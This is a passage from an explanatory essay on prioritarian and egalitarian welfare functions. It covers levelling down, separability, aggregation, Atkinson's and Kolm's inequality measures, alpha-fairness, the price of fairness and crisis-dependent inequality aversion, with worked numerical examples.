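Priority also helps Bo if he instead has constant pain that money cannot relieve. Maximising total utility gives him no compensation for this pain. But if his well-being is 2√y − 5 and g is the logarithm, he gets about 60 units and Ana about 40. The pain keeps his well-being low, so the gains he does get from money count for more.

### Levelling down

Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Nearly all of them also value well-being, since otherwise they would have no reason to prefer everyone flourishing to everyone being equally miserable. Parfit separates their concern from worries about envy or domination by imagining a divided world. Half its people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. He asks whether it would be better if everyone were at 140.

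The average would fall from 150 to 140, but a telic egalitarian can say that ending the inequality makes up for the loss. Prioritarians can also prefer 140 for everyone, because the people who gain start out worse off than the people who lose. With the power functions, they do so if γ is above about 1.2. Parfit contrasted both views with deontic egalitarianism, which objects to inequality only as an injustice that somebody committed. A deontic egalitarian would not object to the gap between the two halves, because nobody caused it or maintains it.

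Telic egalitarians face what Parfit called the levelling-down objection. Suppose a disaster brings the better off down to the level of everyone else and benefits nobody. Telic egalitarians must say that this change is in one way for the better, because it removes the inequality. If natural inequalities count too, they must also say that it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for the blind. Many people find this impossible to believe. Prioritarians do not have to say it, because on their view a loss that benefits nobody is in no way better.

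Telic egalitarians need not recommend levelling down. Moderates, as Parfit called them, think the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality when nobody benefits. Parfit argued that this view does not make equality trivial. If everyone starts at 100 and half the people rise to 101, the new inequality and the benefit are both small. If half rise to 200, both are large. A moderate can welcome all such changes and still reject one that takes half the people to 200 and the other half down to 70. The levelling down objection still applies to moderates, because they count the equality gained by levelling down as a good.

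The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the levelling down objection rests on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He thinks this view is false because it would be bad if the worst murderers fared better than the kindest saints, even if this was not bad for any of them.

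Parfit thought that comparing saints with murderers came too close to assuming that inequality is bad, so he asked about the murderers alone. People who believe in retribution think it bad if murderers escape the punishment they deserve, even if punishing them would benefit no one. Parfit rejected retribution because it seems to require an impossible kind of free will. He did not think the lack of benefit was enough reason to reject it.

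Another counterexample concerns a woman who could conceive now and have a child whose life would be barely worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a different, happy child. Having the first child seems worse, yet it is not worse for that child, who would otherwise never exist, or for the happy child, who is never born.

Adler and Holtug give two prioritarian replies. The first widens the person-affecting view to count the benefit of existing. If the woman had waited, the happy child would have had a good life, which can make waiting the better outcome. Levelling down still isn't better in any respect, because it benefits nobody, existing or merely possible. This reply assumes that existing can be better for someone than never existing, which many philosophers deny.

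The other reply is that examples are enough to support the objection, without a general principle. Suppose one outcome has levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5, and another has levels of 3, 7, 10 and 15. Calling the first better in any respect seems to overlook the worst off, who are much worse off in it. But this example works only against egalitarians who measure inequality by the absolute gaps between people. The Gini coefficient, a common measure that compares the gaps with the average, is 0.33 for the first outcome and 0.28 for the second, so an egalitarian who uses it would call the second more equal.

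Temkin's counterexamples show that an outcome might be bad without being bad for anyone, but they do not explain why inequality in particular should be bad in this way. Temkin's explanation is that inequality is comparatively unfair. Hausman (2014) asks whether this adds anything. Two people have a pleasant day's hike, and the happier one also happens to see an eagle. If "comparatively unfair" only means "unequal", we still do not know what was bad about the happier hiker being the one to see it. Parfit judged that the levelling-down objection has great force but is not decisive. Shlomi Segall, in *In defense of priority (and equality)*, argues that prioritarians cannot consistently use the objection, because when risk is involved they must reject a related principle about what is good for individuals.

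### Whether other people's levels matter

Prioritarians and egalitarians disagree most clearly about separability. Prioritarians ignore the well-being of people whom a choice does not affect, but egalitarians generally cannot, because whether a benefit widens or narrows inequality depends on how well off everyone else is.

Parfit's best-known argument for ignoring people whom a choice does not affect appeared in *Reasons and Persons*, where he attacked the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because the happier they were, the more likely a new life is to lower the average. Parfit thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to the decision. Adler and Holtug apply the same argument to populations of a fixed size, using a rule that gives the lowest level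 of well-being a weight of 3, the middle level 2 and the highest 1. In their example, the choice does not affect Rick, who lives far from Able and Baker.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 50 | 54 |
| Baker | 100 | 90 |
| Score if Rick is at 70 | 390 | 392 |
| Score if Rick is at 10 | 230 | 228 |

If Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off of the three, and his gain of 4 counts for 12 against Baker's loss of 10. If Rick is at 10, Able has only the middle weight, so his gain counts for 8 and the ranking reverses. Whatever Rick's level, a prioritarian who uses the logarithm prefers A, and one who sets γ at 2 prefers B.

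Separability also has a practical advantage. A planner who accepts it can ignore anyone the decision will not affect, such as the dead or people in distant places, without finding out how well off they are or were.

Temkin (2003) replies in *Equality, Priority or What?* that the well-being of unaffected people should sometimes matter. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit. In the first version, the inhabitants are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the second they are much worse off. Their absolute level of well-being and the size of the benefit are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger personal sacrifice in the second version.

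Prioritarians must hold that diverting the asteroid is equally valuable in both versions. Adler and Holtug suggest that prioritarians can explain the apparent difference as regret. When the inhabitants are the best off in the universe, it is a pity that the travellers cannot send the asteroid to a poorer planet. That regret might make the case feel different, but it gives the travellers no reason to sacrifice more in one version than in the other. A prioritarian must therefore reject Temkin's judgement about the sacrifice, just as an egalitarian must accept that Rick's situation can determine what we should do for Able and Baker.

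### One ranking with two justifications

A planner who adds up a concave function of well-being may still be an egalitarian. Suppose two people are at levels 4 and 16, and the function is the square root. The sum is 2 + 4 = 6, and two people at level 9 would also score 6. Economists call 9 the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Two people at 9 have 18 units between them, 2 fewer than the actual total of 20. An egalitarian can treat those 2 units as a measure of how bad the inequality is and rank outcomes by total well-being minus this amount. This gives the same ranking as the sum of square roots.

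The cost behaves as a measure of inequality should. It is zero when everyone has the same level, and moving 2 units from the better-off person to the worse-off one reduces it from 2 to about 0.8. Adler and Holtug cite a general theorem that any ranking that satisfies the Pareto conditions, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton and continuity, as every prioritarian ranking does, can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality.

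An egalitarian and a prioritarian can therefore rank every pair of outcomes the same way and disagree only about why one is better. Suppose the person at 16 falls to 4. The prioritarian says that the sum of square roots has fallen from 6 to 4 and that nothing has improved. The egalitarian says that the total has fallen by 12, but that the loss from inequality has also fallen by 2, which is a real but much smaller improvement. Both rank the change as worse, so levelling down is a problem only for the egalitarian's explanation, and a planner who only needs a ranking has no reason to choose between the two views.

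*Prioritarianism* (2014), a survey article, discusses an argument in which the philosopher Ingmar Persson tries to use the levelling-down objection against prioritarians. Levelling down removes the benefits that matter least, those enjoyed at the highest levels, so the average moral value of the remaining benefits rises. In the example, it rises from 0.3 per unit of well-being (6 divided by 20) to 0.5 (4 divided by 8). A prioritarian can reply that the average has no moral importance and that the aim is to increase the sum, which falls from 6 to 4.

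Some egalitarian rankings cannot be written as a sum of g(u). The rule that gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 is an example, because Able's weight depends on how well off Rick is. In *What is the difference between (moderate) egalitarianism and prioritarianism?*, Karsten Klint Jensen notes that the common definition of egalitarianism does not separate egalitarian rankings from prioritarian ones, and proposes excluding rankings that satisfy separability. The two views would then always disagree about some outcomes as well as about reasons. But someone who cares about equality for its own sake and measures it in a way that satisfies separability would no longer count as an egalitarian.

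### Many small benefits against one large one

Because prioritarians add up weighted benefits, enough small benefits to people who are well off can outweigh a large benefit to someone in a terrible condition. Suppose a planner can raise one person from level 1 to level 10, or raise many people from 90 to 91. With the logarithm as g, the large benefit is worth log 10, about 2.303, and each small one is worth log(91/90), about 0.01105, so 209 small benefits outweigh the large one. When γ is 2, the large benefit is worth 0.9 and each small one 1/8,190, so 7,371 small benefits exactly balance it.

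| γ | People who must rise from 90 to 91 to outweigh one person's rise from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 209 |
| 2 | 7,372 |
| 3 | 366,881 |

Critics object that no number of such benefits should be enough. They say that if we can help someone in agony, we should not leave them there to spare other people a mild headache, however many people that is. Each of those people would have little to complain about. On this view, the mistake is adding the small claims together, so changing their weights cannot correct it.

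Raising γ makes the required number larger but never infinite. Since g is strictly increasing, each small benefit has some positive value, and enough of them will exceed any fixed amount. The one exception is when γ is 1 or more and a person is at exactly zero. In that case g falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, so lifting someone from zero would be worth more than any number of other benefits. This exception is a poor answer to the critics because it depends on where the scale of well-being begins.

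Prioritarians can point out that the small benefits in this example are not trivial. Each is a whole unit of lifetime well-being, a ninth of what the badly off person would gain, and avoiding a headache would be worth far less. If each small benefit were a thousandth of a unit, about 207,000 people would have to receive one to outweigh the large benefit on the logarithmic function. This makes the example less shocking, though the critics' claim was about any number of people.

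A stronger reply is that refusing to add up benefits leads to worse results. Leximin compares the worst-off people in two outcomes first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. It satisfies every condition in the earlier table except continuity. Adler and Holtug imagine that Darsh and a group of other people have the same serious chronic illness, and that Darsh also gets tension headaches, which leave him slightly worse off than the rest. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill even if there are thousands of others.

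A threshold only partly avoids both extremes. The philosopher Roger Crisp's sufficiency view gives absolute priority to people below a certain level, which he sets at the point above which people no longer warrant compassion. With a threshold at 50, no number of people at 90 could outweigh the person at 1. But benefits below the threshold still add up, so with the logarithm, 112 people rising from 48 to 49 would outweigh the rise from 1 to 10. A tiny loss to somebody just below the threshold would also matter more than large gains to any number of people just above it.

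Crisp counts all benefits above his threshold equally. Adler and Holtug object with a case in which half the population lives for 300 years and half for 100, well-being is proportional to length of life, and everyone is at or above the threshold. Crisp would be indifferent between this and a world where everyone lives for 200 years, yet the equal lives seem better.

Prioritarians can also argue step by step. Helping a thousand people who are slightly better off, each with a slightly smaller benefit, seems better than helping one person. Another thousandfold increase in numbers seems to justify another slight reduction in the benefit, and so on. After enough steps, the comparison is between one person in agony and an enormous number of people with headaches. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, curing the headaches is better. The critics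 must reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over. Some would do that rather than accept the conclusion, but they must then explain where the small claims stop counting. Utilitarians can use the same argument and need it more, because with the plain sum only ten people have to rise from 90 to 91 to outweigh helping the one person.

### Responsibility and desert

The basic function does not depend on how people came to be badly off. Crisp (2003) discusses a case of Temkin's in which John is much worse off than Judy, either through his own free choice or through bad luck. Temkin thinks a compassionate person would feel concern for John either way but would be less inclined to help him if his situation was his own fault. If John's and Judy's levels are the same in both versions, W has the same value in both, and a given benefit to John raises it by the same amount.

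Parfit set aside the question of desert by assuming that nobody in his examples deserved to be better off than anyone else. In *Prioritarianism*, Arneson considers the idea that a benefit is worth more if it goes to someone who has struggled to be decent to other people. Adler and Norheim call it an important criticism that the theory neglects responsibility, and their volume has a chapter on how to refine the theory to include it. A planner who took responsibility into account would need to know more than everyone's level of well-being, and would sometimes have to give different weights to two people who are equally badly off.

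## Setting the degree of inequality aversion and its cost in total utility

The conditions that lead to prioritarianism do not fix the value of γ, which can change who gets more. With γ at ½, Ana gets 61 of the 100 units that she and Bo share, and with γ at 2 she gets 39. A planner choosing γ needs to know what each value means in practice and how much it reduces total well-being. Economists first worked this out for incomes.

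### Atkinson's index

Dalton's transfer principle ranks some distributions of income but not all of them. A Lorenz curve shows how much of the total the poorest person has, then the poorest two together, and so on. Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2009), in *Fair welfare maximization*, review the classical result: if two distributions have the same total and the first one's curve is nowhere below the second's, every symmetric concave welfare function ranks the first at least as high. If the curves cross, the functions disagree. Suppose three people have incomes of either 10, 40 and 40, or 12, 26 and 52. The curves cross because the poorest person has more in the second case, but the poorest two together have 38 instead of 50. The sum of square roots is slightly higher for the first distribution, while the sum of logarithms is higher for the second.

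To settle such cases, Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 that planners add up

x^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or log x when ε = 1,

where x is a person's income and ε (epsilon) is zero or more. This is the same formula as the power form of the priority function, applied to income instead of well-being. Atkinson adapted it from the theory of risk, where economists use it to describe how much a person dislikes gambles.

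He also gave the parameter a meaning in money, through the equally distributed equivalent. For a list of incomes, this is

xₑ = [(x₁^(1 − ε) + … + xₙ^(1 − ε)) / n]^(1/(1 − ε)).

When ε is 1, xₑ is the geometric mean of the incomes. Atkinson's index, 1 − xₑ/x̄, is the proportion by which xₑ falls short of average income, x̄. The results for two people with incomes of 10 and 40 (average 25) are as follows.

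| ε | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Limit as ε grows | 10 | 0.60 |

An index of 0.20 means that the two people could lose a fifth of their combined income, 10 of the 50 units, and the outcome would be just as good if they split the remaining 40 equally. The index therefore depends on a judgment about how much inequality matters as well as on how spread out incomes are, so two economists with the same data will report different amounts of inequality if they choose different values of ε.

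Doubling every income leaves the index unchanged. Similarly, under Atkinson's functions, if all the resources grow by some factor, each person's optimal allocation grows by the same factor. Diakonikolas, Fazel and Orecchia (2018) note in *Width-Independence Beyond Linear Objectives* that these are the only functions with this property, apart from versions multiplied by a constant or with a constant added. The currency in which a planner records incomes therefore makes no difference.

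### The leaky bucket

In 1975, the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost because of administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked how large a leak people would accept before they preferred not to redistribute.

The value of ε determines how much of a transfer can be lost before a planner should reject it. In Atkinson's sum, a small gain to a person with income x has weight 1/x^ε, so at incomes of 10 and 40, a pound counts 4^ε times as much when it goes to the poorer person. With ε at 0.5, a planner should accept a small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one if at least half of it arrives. With ε at 1, a quarter is enough, and with ε at 2, about 6 pence in the pound. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) gives the same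 rule for well-being. A loss of (u_j/u_i)^α units to a better-off person at level u_j cancels out a one-unit gain to a person at level u_i, where α is the aversion parameter.

These figures apply only to the first pound, because the tolerated leak shrinks as the incomes get closer. If half of every transfer is lost and ε is 1, transfers should stop when the richer person has twice as much as the poorer, at incomes of 30 and 15. The richer person has then given up 10 and the poorer has received 5. With ε at 2, transfers should continue until the incomes are about 25 and 18. With ε at 0.5, no transfer would be an improvement.

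Answers to the bucket question depend on how far apart the two people are, so someone who says "I would accept a leak of half" has not yet chosen a value of ε. That answer implies an ε of 0.5 if one person has four times as much as the other, and 1 if one has twice as much. Chen and Hooker object more generally that the parameter has no apparent meaning outside the formula. They prefer a parameter measured in units of well-being, which they call Δ. People whose well-being is within Δ of the lowest level get priority, and the total counts for the rest. A health planner could then discuss a gap in QALYs instead of an exponent. However, *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) reports that rules of this kind can violate the Pigou-Dalton principle, which the power functions always satisfy.

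### Two curvatures in one number

Atkinson's ε describes the value of income, so it combines two things: how quickly the well-being from extra income falls, and how much priority the worse off should have. Suppose that everyone's well-being is

u(x) = x^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

with η (eta) at least 0 and below 1, and that the planner applies the power form of the priority function with parameter γ. Ignoring constants that don't affect the ranking, and leaving aside the logarithmic case, g(u(x)) is then x raised to the power (1 − η)(1 − γ). Atkinson's exponent is 1 − ε, so

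1 − ε = (1 − η)(1 − γ), which gives ε = η + γ − ηγ.

The formula also holds when γ is 1, and ε is then 1 for any η. For a utilitarian, γ is 0, so ε equals η.

The last term, −ηγ, appears because a more sharply curved utility function brings people's levels of well-being proportionally closer, which weakens the priority function. If γ is above 1, this effect is strong enough that more curvature makes the planner less averse to income inequality overall. With γ at 2 and incomes of 10 and 40, a pound counts 16 times as much for the poorer person if well-being is proportional to income (ε = 2), but only 8 times as much if well-being follows the square root of income (ε = 1.5).

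When η is above 1, the utility formula gives negative numbers, and the power form of g doesn't apply to them. When η is 1, well-being is the logarithm of income, which is negative for incomes below one unit. A planner can add a constant to make well-being positive, but then no single value of ε describes the combined function.

If someone ranks distributions by the sum of the fourth roots of incomes, their ε is 0.75, but we cannot tell from the ranking alone how much of that comes from η and how much from γ. Planners with the same ε but different values of η and γ agree about every distribution when everyone has the same utility curve, but disagree once people differ in how much well-being they get from a resource. In the table, Ana and Bo share 100 units, and Ana gets twice as much well-being as Bo from any amount.

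| η | γ | ε | Best division (Ana, Bo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 72, 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 61, 39 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 56, 44 |

A planner's choice for Ana and Bo would therefore let us tell the curves apart, but only if we knew that the planner believed Ana gets exactly twice as much well-being as Bo from each amount. We couldn't learn this from a list of preferred income distributions, because it wouldn't include that information about well-being.

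### Zero points, absolute gaps and ranks

The power form compares people by the ratio of their levels, so it requires a meaningful zero. When the parameter is 1 or more, levels must also be above zero, a restriction that Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022) include in their definition in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*. Unlike well-being, income has an obvious zero, although business losses can make it negative.

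A common fix is to add a constant to everyone's well-being level, but this changes how much priority the worse-off get. Suppose γ is 1 and two people have well-being of 10 and 40. A small gain counts four times as much for the worse-off person. If the planner adds 20 to both levels, making them 30 and 60, the same gain counts only twice as much.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a function that does not require a zero point on the utility scale. A planner adds up −e^(−κx) across people, where x is a person's utility and κ (kappa) is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. The relative weight on two people's gains depends on the absolute gap between them. With κ at 0.05, a small gain to someone 30 units worse off counts about 4.5 times as much as the same gain to the better-off person, whether their levels are 10 and 40 or −20 and 10.

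Kolm's and Atkinson's measures respond differently when incomes grow. At incomes of 10 and 40, Kolm's equally distributed equivalent is about 19.8, which is 5.2 below the average. Giving both people another 100 units leaves that loss at 5.2, but Atkinson's index with ε at 1 falls from 0.20 to less than 0.01, because 140 is proportionally much closer to 110 than 40 is to 10. If both incomes double instead, Atkinson's index stays the same, while Kolm's loss more than triples, to 17.1. Both measures are defensible, and the choice depends on whether one thinks inequality is unchanged by equal percentage rises or by equal absolute rises. A practical disadvantage of Kolm's is that κ depends on the unit of measurement, so a planner who switches from pounds to pence must divide it by 100.

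A third approach weights incomes by rank. The best known version uses the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their incomes divided by twice their total income, or 0.3 for incomes of 10 and 40. Multiplying average income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient gives an equally distributed equivalent of 17.5. This is the same as a weighted average in which the poorer person's income has a weight of 3 and the richer person's a weight of 1.

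Rank-based rules work for zero and negative levels. But the weights stay at 3 and 1 even if the incomes are 39 and 40, where Atkinson's function with ε = 1 would give the two people almost equal weight. The rules also give up separability, so the choice of what to do about Able and Baker could depend on Rick's level of well-being. Chen and Hooker (2020) add that measures of equality such as the Gini coefficient give no particular priority to the disadvantaged. Narrowing a gap between millionaires can count as much as narrowing one that leaves the very poor better off.

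### Alpha-fairness

Engineers use Atkinson's family under the name α-fairness (alpha-fairness). In 2000 Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand applied it to sharing bandwidth in a communication network, with α as the parameter. An α-fair allocation maximises Atkinson's sum, usually with users' transmission rates in place of incomes. α is the same as γ if we treat the rate as the user's well-being, and the same as ε if we treat it as a resource.

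A small network shows how the parameter works. It has two links in a row, and each can carry one unit of traffic. One user sends data across both links, and each link also has a user who needs only that link. Every unit the first user sends leaves one unit less for each of the other two.

| α | Long-distance user | Each local user | Total rate | Loss of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
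| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 21% |
| Limit as α grows | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 25% |

Maximising the total (α = 0) gives the long-distance user nothing. As α goes to infinity, the allocation approaches the maximin one. Diakonikolas and colleagues match α = 2 to the way TCP, the protocol that controls most internet traffic, shares bandwidth.

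At α = 1, engineers call the allocation proportionally fair. If users move from it to any other feasible allocation, their percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. In the example, moving to equal rates would raise the long-distance user's rate by 50 per cent and lower each of the two local users' rates by 25 per cent, so the changes add up to zero.

Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of people's levels. The mathematician John Nash reached this product in 1950 by a different route, as a solution to bargaining between two people. He showed that it follows from four conditions:

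- Nobody could gain without somebody else losing.
- People in identical positions get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's scale makes no difference.
- Removing options that nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

This derivation seems to single out 1 as the right value of α. Chen and Hooker object in the 2020 paper that the third condition arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness needs. If doubling the numbers on Ana's scale makes no difference, then it also makes no difference whether she benefits twice as much as Bo from everything. They also point out that bargainers start from what each would have without a deal. An unfair starting point can therefore carry over into the result. If two people divide 10 units of well-being and would otherwise have nothing, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If one of them would have 4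 without a deal, it gives that person 7 and the other 3.

Engineers use the same functions to divide limited capacity. In electricity grids, the functions can determine how much of a local transformer's spare capacity each charging car gets. Si Salem and colleagues apply them to caches, which store popular files close to the people who request them, and distinguish fairness in every period from fairness over a whole stretch of time. They argue that fairness over the whole stretch reduces total utility less. Suppose that two users share one unit of capacity, and that they take turns getting a utility of 2 per unit while the other gets 1. Making them equally well off in every period gives each of them 2/3 per period. Giving all the capacity to whoever gets more from it in that period gives each an average of 1, and makes total utility as large as possible.

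Researchers have recently used the family to train groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) trains agents to estimate how much each possible allocation would add to total utility and to fairness, and a central controller then weighs the two. Its main measure of unfairness is the variance of the agents' utilities, and α-fairness is one of the alternatives. In one version, users can change the weight on fairness after training.

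*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) makes α-fairness the agents' common goal, after adding a constant to keep the values positive. In two simulated games where selfish behaviour harms the group, its algorithms reached a higher total than similar algorithms that aimed directly at the total. No allocation can exceed the maximum total, so the older algorithms must have fallen short of it. Fairness seems to have helped the agents learn to cooperate, but this result doesn't show how much total utility is lost to fairness when a planner can find the best allocation.

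### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, define the price of fairness as the fraction of the maximum total utility lost by choosing a fair allocation. For Ana and Bo's 100 units, that maximum is 22.36 units of well-being. The table shows the price of fairness at each value of γ, and how much total well-being falls for each additional unit of well-being Bo gains.

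| γ | Resources (Ana, Bo) | Total well-being | Price of fairness | Fall in total per unit gained by Bo since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 20 | 22.36 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 61, 39 | 21.88 | 2.1% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 21.21 | 5.1% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 39, 61 | 20.27 | 9.4% | 1.24 |
| Limit as γ grows | 20, 80 | 17.89 | 20% | 2.14 |

The first transfers away from the utilitarian division barely reduce total utility because the two people's marginal utilities are equal there. The last transfers reduce it much more because Ana now gains far more from a unit than Bo does. No units are lost in this example, so the total falls only because more of the 100 units go to the person who gets less from them.

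Goel and colleagues propose a way to choose an allocation without fixing a parameter. They consider every welfare function that is symmetric, increasing and concave and equals zero when nobody has anything. For each allocation, they find the function under which it achieves the smallest share of the maximum possible value, and then choose the allocation for which that smallest share is largest. For Ana and Bo, this gives 36 units to her and 64 to him, with well-being of 12 and 8. Every function in the class then reaches at least 89 per cent of its maximum. But the class excludes the logarithm, which is undefined at zero, and treating all the remaining functions as equally relevant is itself a moral choice. A prioritarian with γ of about 2.4 would choose the same division.

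Bertsimas and colleagues also asked how high the price can go in any problem. Their main bound rests on three assumptions. Each person could reach the same maximum if the planner ignored everyone else. The set of attainable utilities is closed and bounded. And it is convex, which means that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. For n people, the price is then at most

1 − min [x^(1 + 1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1 + 1/α) + (n − x)x],

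where the minimum is over values of x from 1 to n. This gives the following limits.

| α | Highest price, 2 people | Highest price, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 33.7% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 56.3% |
| Limit as α grows | 11.1% | 66.9% |

Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples that come within 2.3 percentage points of the bound and usually much closer. For proportional fairness, Cao, Ding and Granot derive the exact worst case in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025). The worst-case loss of total utility is 6.7 per cent for two people, 16.7 per cent for three and 46.7 per cent for ten. The network with two links reaches the three-person worst case at α = 1.

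The price of fairness can approach 100 per cent as the number of people grows. Suppose there are 10 links in a row, each with its own local user, and 90 other users who need all 10 links. Proportional fairness gives each local user a rate of 0.1 and each of the others 0.01, for a total of 1.9. The greatest possible total is 10, so the price is 81 per cent. However, the allocation that achieves a total of 10 gives nothing to 90 of the 100 users. The price of fairness measures only the loss in the total, and it can be highest when maximising the total excludes the most people.

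For this reason, Bertsimas and colleagues measure not only the price of fairness but also how far the lowest utility falls below the level that maximin would guarantee. In the worst case, the lowest utility is a fraction of that level that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/α), where n is the number of people. Raising α protects the worst-off person better but allows a larger loss of total utility. They suggest that a manager should look at how both quantities change with α and choose one value for many decisions, instead of choosing again in every case. In air traffic control, one of their applications, airlines with competing interests are unlikely to accept a rule whose balance between fairness and total utility changes with each day's schedule.

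The first assumption fails for Ana and Bo, because she could reach a well-being of 20 and he only 10. Maximin can therefore reduce their total well-being by 20 per cent, which exceeds the limit of 11.1 per cent for two people with equal maximums. When one maximum is twice the other, the limit rises to 36 per cent. Rescaling each person's well-being so that the maximum is 1 would restore the assumption, and equal shares would then not reduce the total. But, like Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule, rescaling would remove Bo's disadvantage from the calculation.

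Actual problems are often far from the worst case. If everybody has the same concave utility curve and shares a fixed stock, the utilitarian division is already equal, so fairness doesn't lower total utility. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites a finding that the price of fairness is small in a standard model of kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap them. A prioritarian can also reject the word "price", because the weighted sum, which they think is what matters, has gone up even though the unweighted total has fallen.

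### Letting aversion depend on overall welfare

With a fixed ε or γ, a planner's aversion to proportional inequality is the same whether overall welfare is high or low. In medicine, aversion to inequality seems to weaken in emergencies. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but many emergency guidelines give priority to the patients most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal in allocating ventilators. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, propose a family of welfare functions that become more utilitarian as overall welfare falls and closer to maximin as it rises.

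Echenique and colleagues show that it can be incoherent to use the utilitarian rule in a crisis, defined as welfare below a set threshold, and maximin above that threshold. Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients and doubles the survival chance of whoever gets it. Without it, the weaker patient has a 10 per cent chance and the stronger patient 50. The utilitarian rule gives it to the stronger patient, and average survival is 55 per cent. Maximin gives it to the weaker patient, and the lowest chance is 20 per cent. If the threshold is 40 per cent, the utilitarian rule puts welfare at 55, which is not a crisis, so the planner should have used maximin. But maximin puts welfare at 20, which is a crisis, so the planner should have used the utilitarian rule.

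Their solution is to require consistency. The level of welfare that determines the rule must be the same as the level that the rule then produces. In their simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the average survival chance and the lowest one, with v itself as the weight on the lowest:

v = (1 − v) · average + v · lowest, so v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

The table applies this to 100 patients and 40 ventilators, with the same survival chances as before.

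| Weaker patients | Who has priority | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Welfare, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The weaker | 62 | 20% | 0.437 |
| 10 | The stronger | 66 | 10% | 0.423 |
| 30 | The weaker | 46 | 20% | 0.365 |
| 30 | The stronger | 58 | 10% | 0.392 |

With 10 weaker patients, they should go first, even though this saves 4 fewer lives in expectation. With 30, putting them first would save 12 fewer, and the stronger patients should have priority. A prioritarian who applies a power function to survival chances could not change the priority order as the number of patients grows. Because the ventilator doubles everybody's chance, the weaker patient always comes first if γ is above 1 and the stronger if it is below 1, regardless of the number of ventilators.

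A planner with a fixed aversion to inequality would make the same two choices, though, if they always put a weight of 0.4 on the lowest chance and 0.6 on the average. In this example, the crisis raises the number of lives lost by protecting the weakest, which is enough to change the decision. A hospital's change of policy in an emergency is therefore weak evidence that its values have changed.

A better test keeps the proportions fixed. If two patients can be given either survival chances of 20 and 80 per cent or 40 per cent each, the formula scores the unequal option at 0.385 and the equal one at 0.4, so the equal option ranks higher. When every chance is halved, the ranking reverses, because the unequal option (10 and 40 per cent) scores 0.217 and the equal one 0.2. Atkinson's functions never reverse a ranking when all the chances change in proportion. Echenique and colleagues take as their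 main axiom that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it remains better when both shrink in proportion. They argue that inequality is tolerable for the sake of survival but not in times of abundance.

Kolm's exponential function also satisfies this axiom, and it is separable. The new functions are not separable, because the well-being of people unaffected by a choice can raise or lower overall welfare and so change the rule. But they fit the idea that a crisis is a condition of a whole society, which a sum of separate terms cannot express.

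One could equally hold that the worst off need more protection when times are bad. Echenique and colleagues also characterise functions of this opposite kind, and suggest using them for vaccination, to protect the most vulnerable first while immunity is low and aim for efficiency later. In their most extreme example, the planner follows maximin until everyone reaches a certain level, then maximises the total. This resembles Crisp's sufficiency view, but Crisp adds up the weighted benefits of everyone below the threshold, whereas this planner considers only the worst-off person.

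## How the curvature is estimated

Nobody can observe a utility curve directly, so economists infer η, the curvature of well-being over income, from what people do or report. They mostly use surveys to estimate aversion to inequality (γ over well-being, ε over income). *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the UK Treasury, puts the plausible range of η for the UK at 1 to 1.5. A pound counts twice as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median if η is 1, and 2.8 times as much if η is 1.5.

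### Insurance, saving, taxes and life satisfaction

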